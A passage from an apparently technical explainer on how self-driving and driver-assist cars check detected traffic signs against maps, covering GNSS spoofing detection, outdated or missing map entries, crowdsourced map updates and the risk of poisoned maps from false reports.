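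Checks on the signals themselves don't depend on the size of the error. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has built a portable detector that works in a moving vehicle and can tell false signals from real ones even when both are equally strong, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* (2026), which gives no error rates. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast authentication data that lets a receiver check where a signal's content comes from, but Aldeen and colleagues note that most self-driving vehicles on the road have older hardware that can't use it.

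Once the software suspects spoofing, it can turn off the distance check, just as it would when the protection level is too high.

### Missing, removed and temporary signs

A gate can also fail when the position is right but the map is wrong. The table shows what happens in several designs, assuming the camera reads every visible stop sign or light correctly.

| Design | Real sign missing from the map | Removed sign still on the map | Temporary sign between junctions |
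|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on mapped signs | Missed sign | No reaction | Missed sign |
| Gate on mapped junctions | Correct stop, if the junction is mapped | No reaction | Missed sign |
| Map weighted against the camera | Correct stop, if the image is clear | No reaction | Correct stop, if the image is clear |
| Search region for mapped lights | Missed light | Needless stop | Missed light |
| Map alone | Missed sign | Needless stop | Missed sign |
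| Either camera or map | Correct stop | Needless stop | Correct stop |

If a sign has been removed but is still on the map, a gate that accepts only mapped signs causes no immediate problem, because the camera has nothing to detect. But the gate would still accept a forged sign or a picture on a billboard at that spot. The weighted design gives these results only if it never assigns zero probability to a sign missing from the map.

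Signs missing from the map can easily cause more wrong rejections than position errors do. In a system that accepts a detected sign only when the map shows one within a set radius, a designer might choose a radius that rejects one real sign in 1,000 because of position errors. If the map lacks one sign in 100, the system rejects about ten more per 1,000. A wider radius won't help with those unless another mapped sign is nearby.

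Out-of-date maps are common in production cars. With few exceptions, their maps don't update online, according to Auto.cz. OKDiario's *Why does the speed limit recognition in your car keep getting it* reports that Citroën's handbook for the C5 Aircross lists incorrect or outdated maps among the causes of wrong speed limits. The owner of one such car saw it display a 60 mph limit on a 30 mph street. The car also kept showing 5 mph for more than three miles after leaving a car park, although it had a map to compare with the sign.

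The typical failure at roadworks is a missed limit. Playtech's *Recunoașterea indicatoarelor afișează limite greșite* describes a car that passes a temporary limit and continues to show the old one. The car could then drive through the roadworks too fast if its cruise control follows the displayed limit. Playtech adds that Volvo's cars use both the camera and the map and change which one has priority depending on the situation, but it doesn't give the rule.

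In HERE's patent, the map data on which places to ignore can also go out of date. If the authorities later put a real stop sign at one of these places, the car will ignore it until somebody corrects the map.

### How many cars it takes to update a map

Cars that report the signs they pass could keep maps more current than survey vehicles can. In the system that Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulated, a car compares its detections with its own map and reports any change to a server, which then requests detections from other cars in the area until the new map is good enough to send out.

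The team varied the number of contributing cars from 5 to 50 and ran each setting ten times. Each simulated camera missed about 10% of signs and misidentified about 5% of those it detected. The F1 score, which falls when the map omits real signs or includes nonexistent ones, was about 0.75 with five cars and about 0.95 with more than 25. Adding cars beyond roughly 30 barely reduced such mistakes, but it continued to improve the accuracy of the signs' positions.

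If missing and false signs were equally common, a score of 0.75 would mean about eight of each on this stretch of 33 real signs, and a score of 0.95 would mean fewer than two of each. Even with the better map, a system that accepts only mapped signs would reject about one real sign in 20. These figures are for a map built entirely from the cars' detections, so a system that starts with a good survey and uses detections only to correct it should do better.

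The study measured the quality of the map, not how quickly changes reach it. That speed depends on traffic. In a hypothetical example, if 30 contributing cars pass a new sign every day, the server could have enough data within a day, but on a country road with one such car a day, it would need a month. Every car then has to download the new map, and it may do so only once a year.

Jalopnik's *How Does Google Maps Know The Speed Limit* explains that Google treats a lasting change in drivers' speeds as a hint that the limit may have changed. Google then looks for news from local governments and more recent images of the road. This takes longer than relying on drivers' speeds alone, but it prevents slow traffic from changing the limit on the map without other evidence.

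### Poisoned maps

A system that learns from its users can also learn false information from them. In February 2020, Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 second-hand phones along a street, and Google Maps changed the street from green to red, as if it were congested. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) describes this case and warns that false reports and simulated phones could do the same remotely. The paper is about traffic, and a traffic jam needs less evidence than a permanent stop sign, but a server that accepts sign reports from cars also has to trust devices it doesn't control.

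A poisoned map affects a car in the ways listed in the table. A false deletion has the same effect as a sign missing from the map, so a system that accepts only mapped signs rejects the real one. A false entry has the same effect as a removed sign that is still on the map. A system that relies only on the map stops needlessly, and one that checks detected signs against the map can accept a forged sign that matches the entry. A poisoned map affects every car that downloads it, whereas GNSS spoofing affects only receivers within range of the transmitter.

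Spoofing detection in the reporting car is little help if the car's owner is the attacker. Raponi and colleagues therefore also consider checks on the server, such as looking for large groups of devices whose positions jump instantly. This monitoring takes a lot of computing and threatens drivers' privacy.

Requiring reports from more cars before updating the map makes it harder to corrupt with false reports, but it also delays updates when a sign has really changed. Under a simple majority rule, an attacker would need three of five reports, or 16 of 30. Both problems are worse on quiet roads, where honest reports arrive slowly and a few false ones can outnumber them.

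The server can require more evidence for some map changes than for others. If a car acts on a detected sign only when the map also shows it, wrongly adding a stop sign to the map does little harm by itself, because the car still won't stop unless its camera detects one. Wrongly deleting a stop sign can make the car drive through a junction without stopping. It would be sensible to add signs after a few reports, but to delete them only after many cars have had a clear view of the spot or the road authority has confirmed the change. If a car stops based on the map alone, additions need just as much care as deletions.
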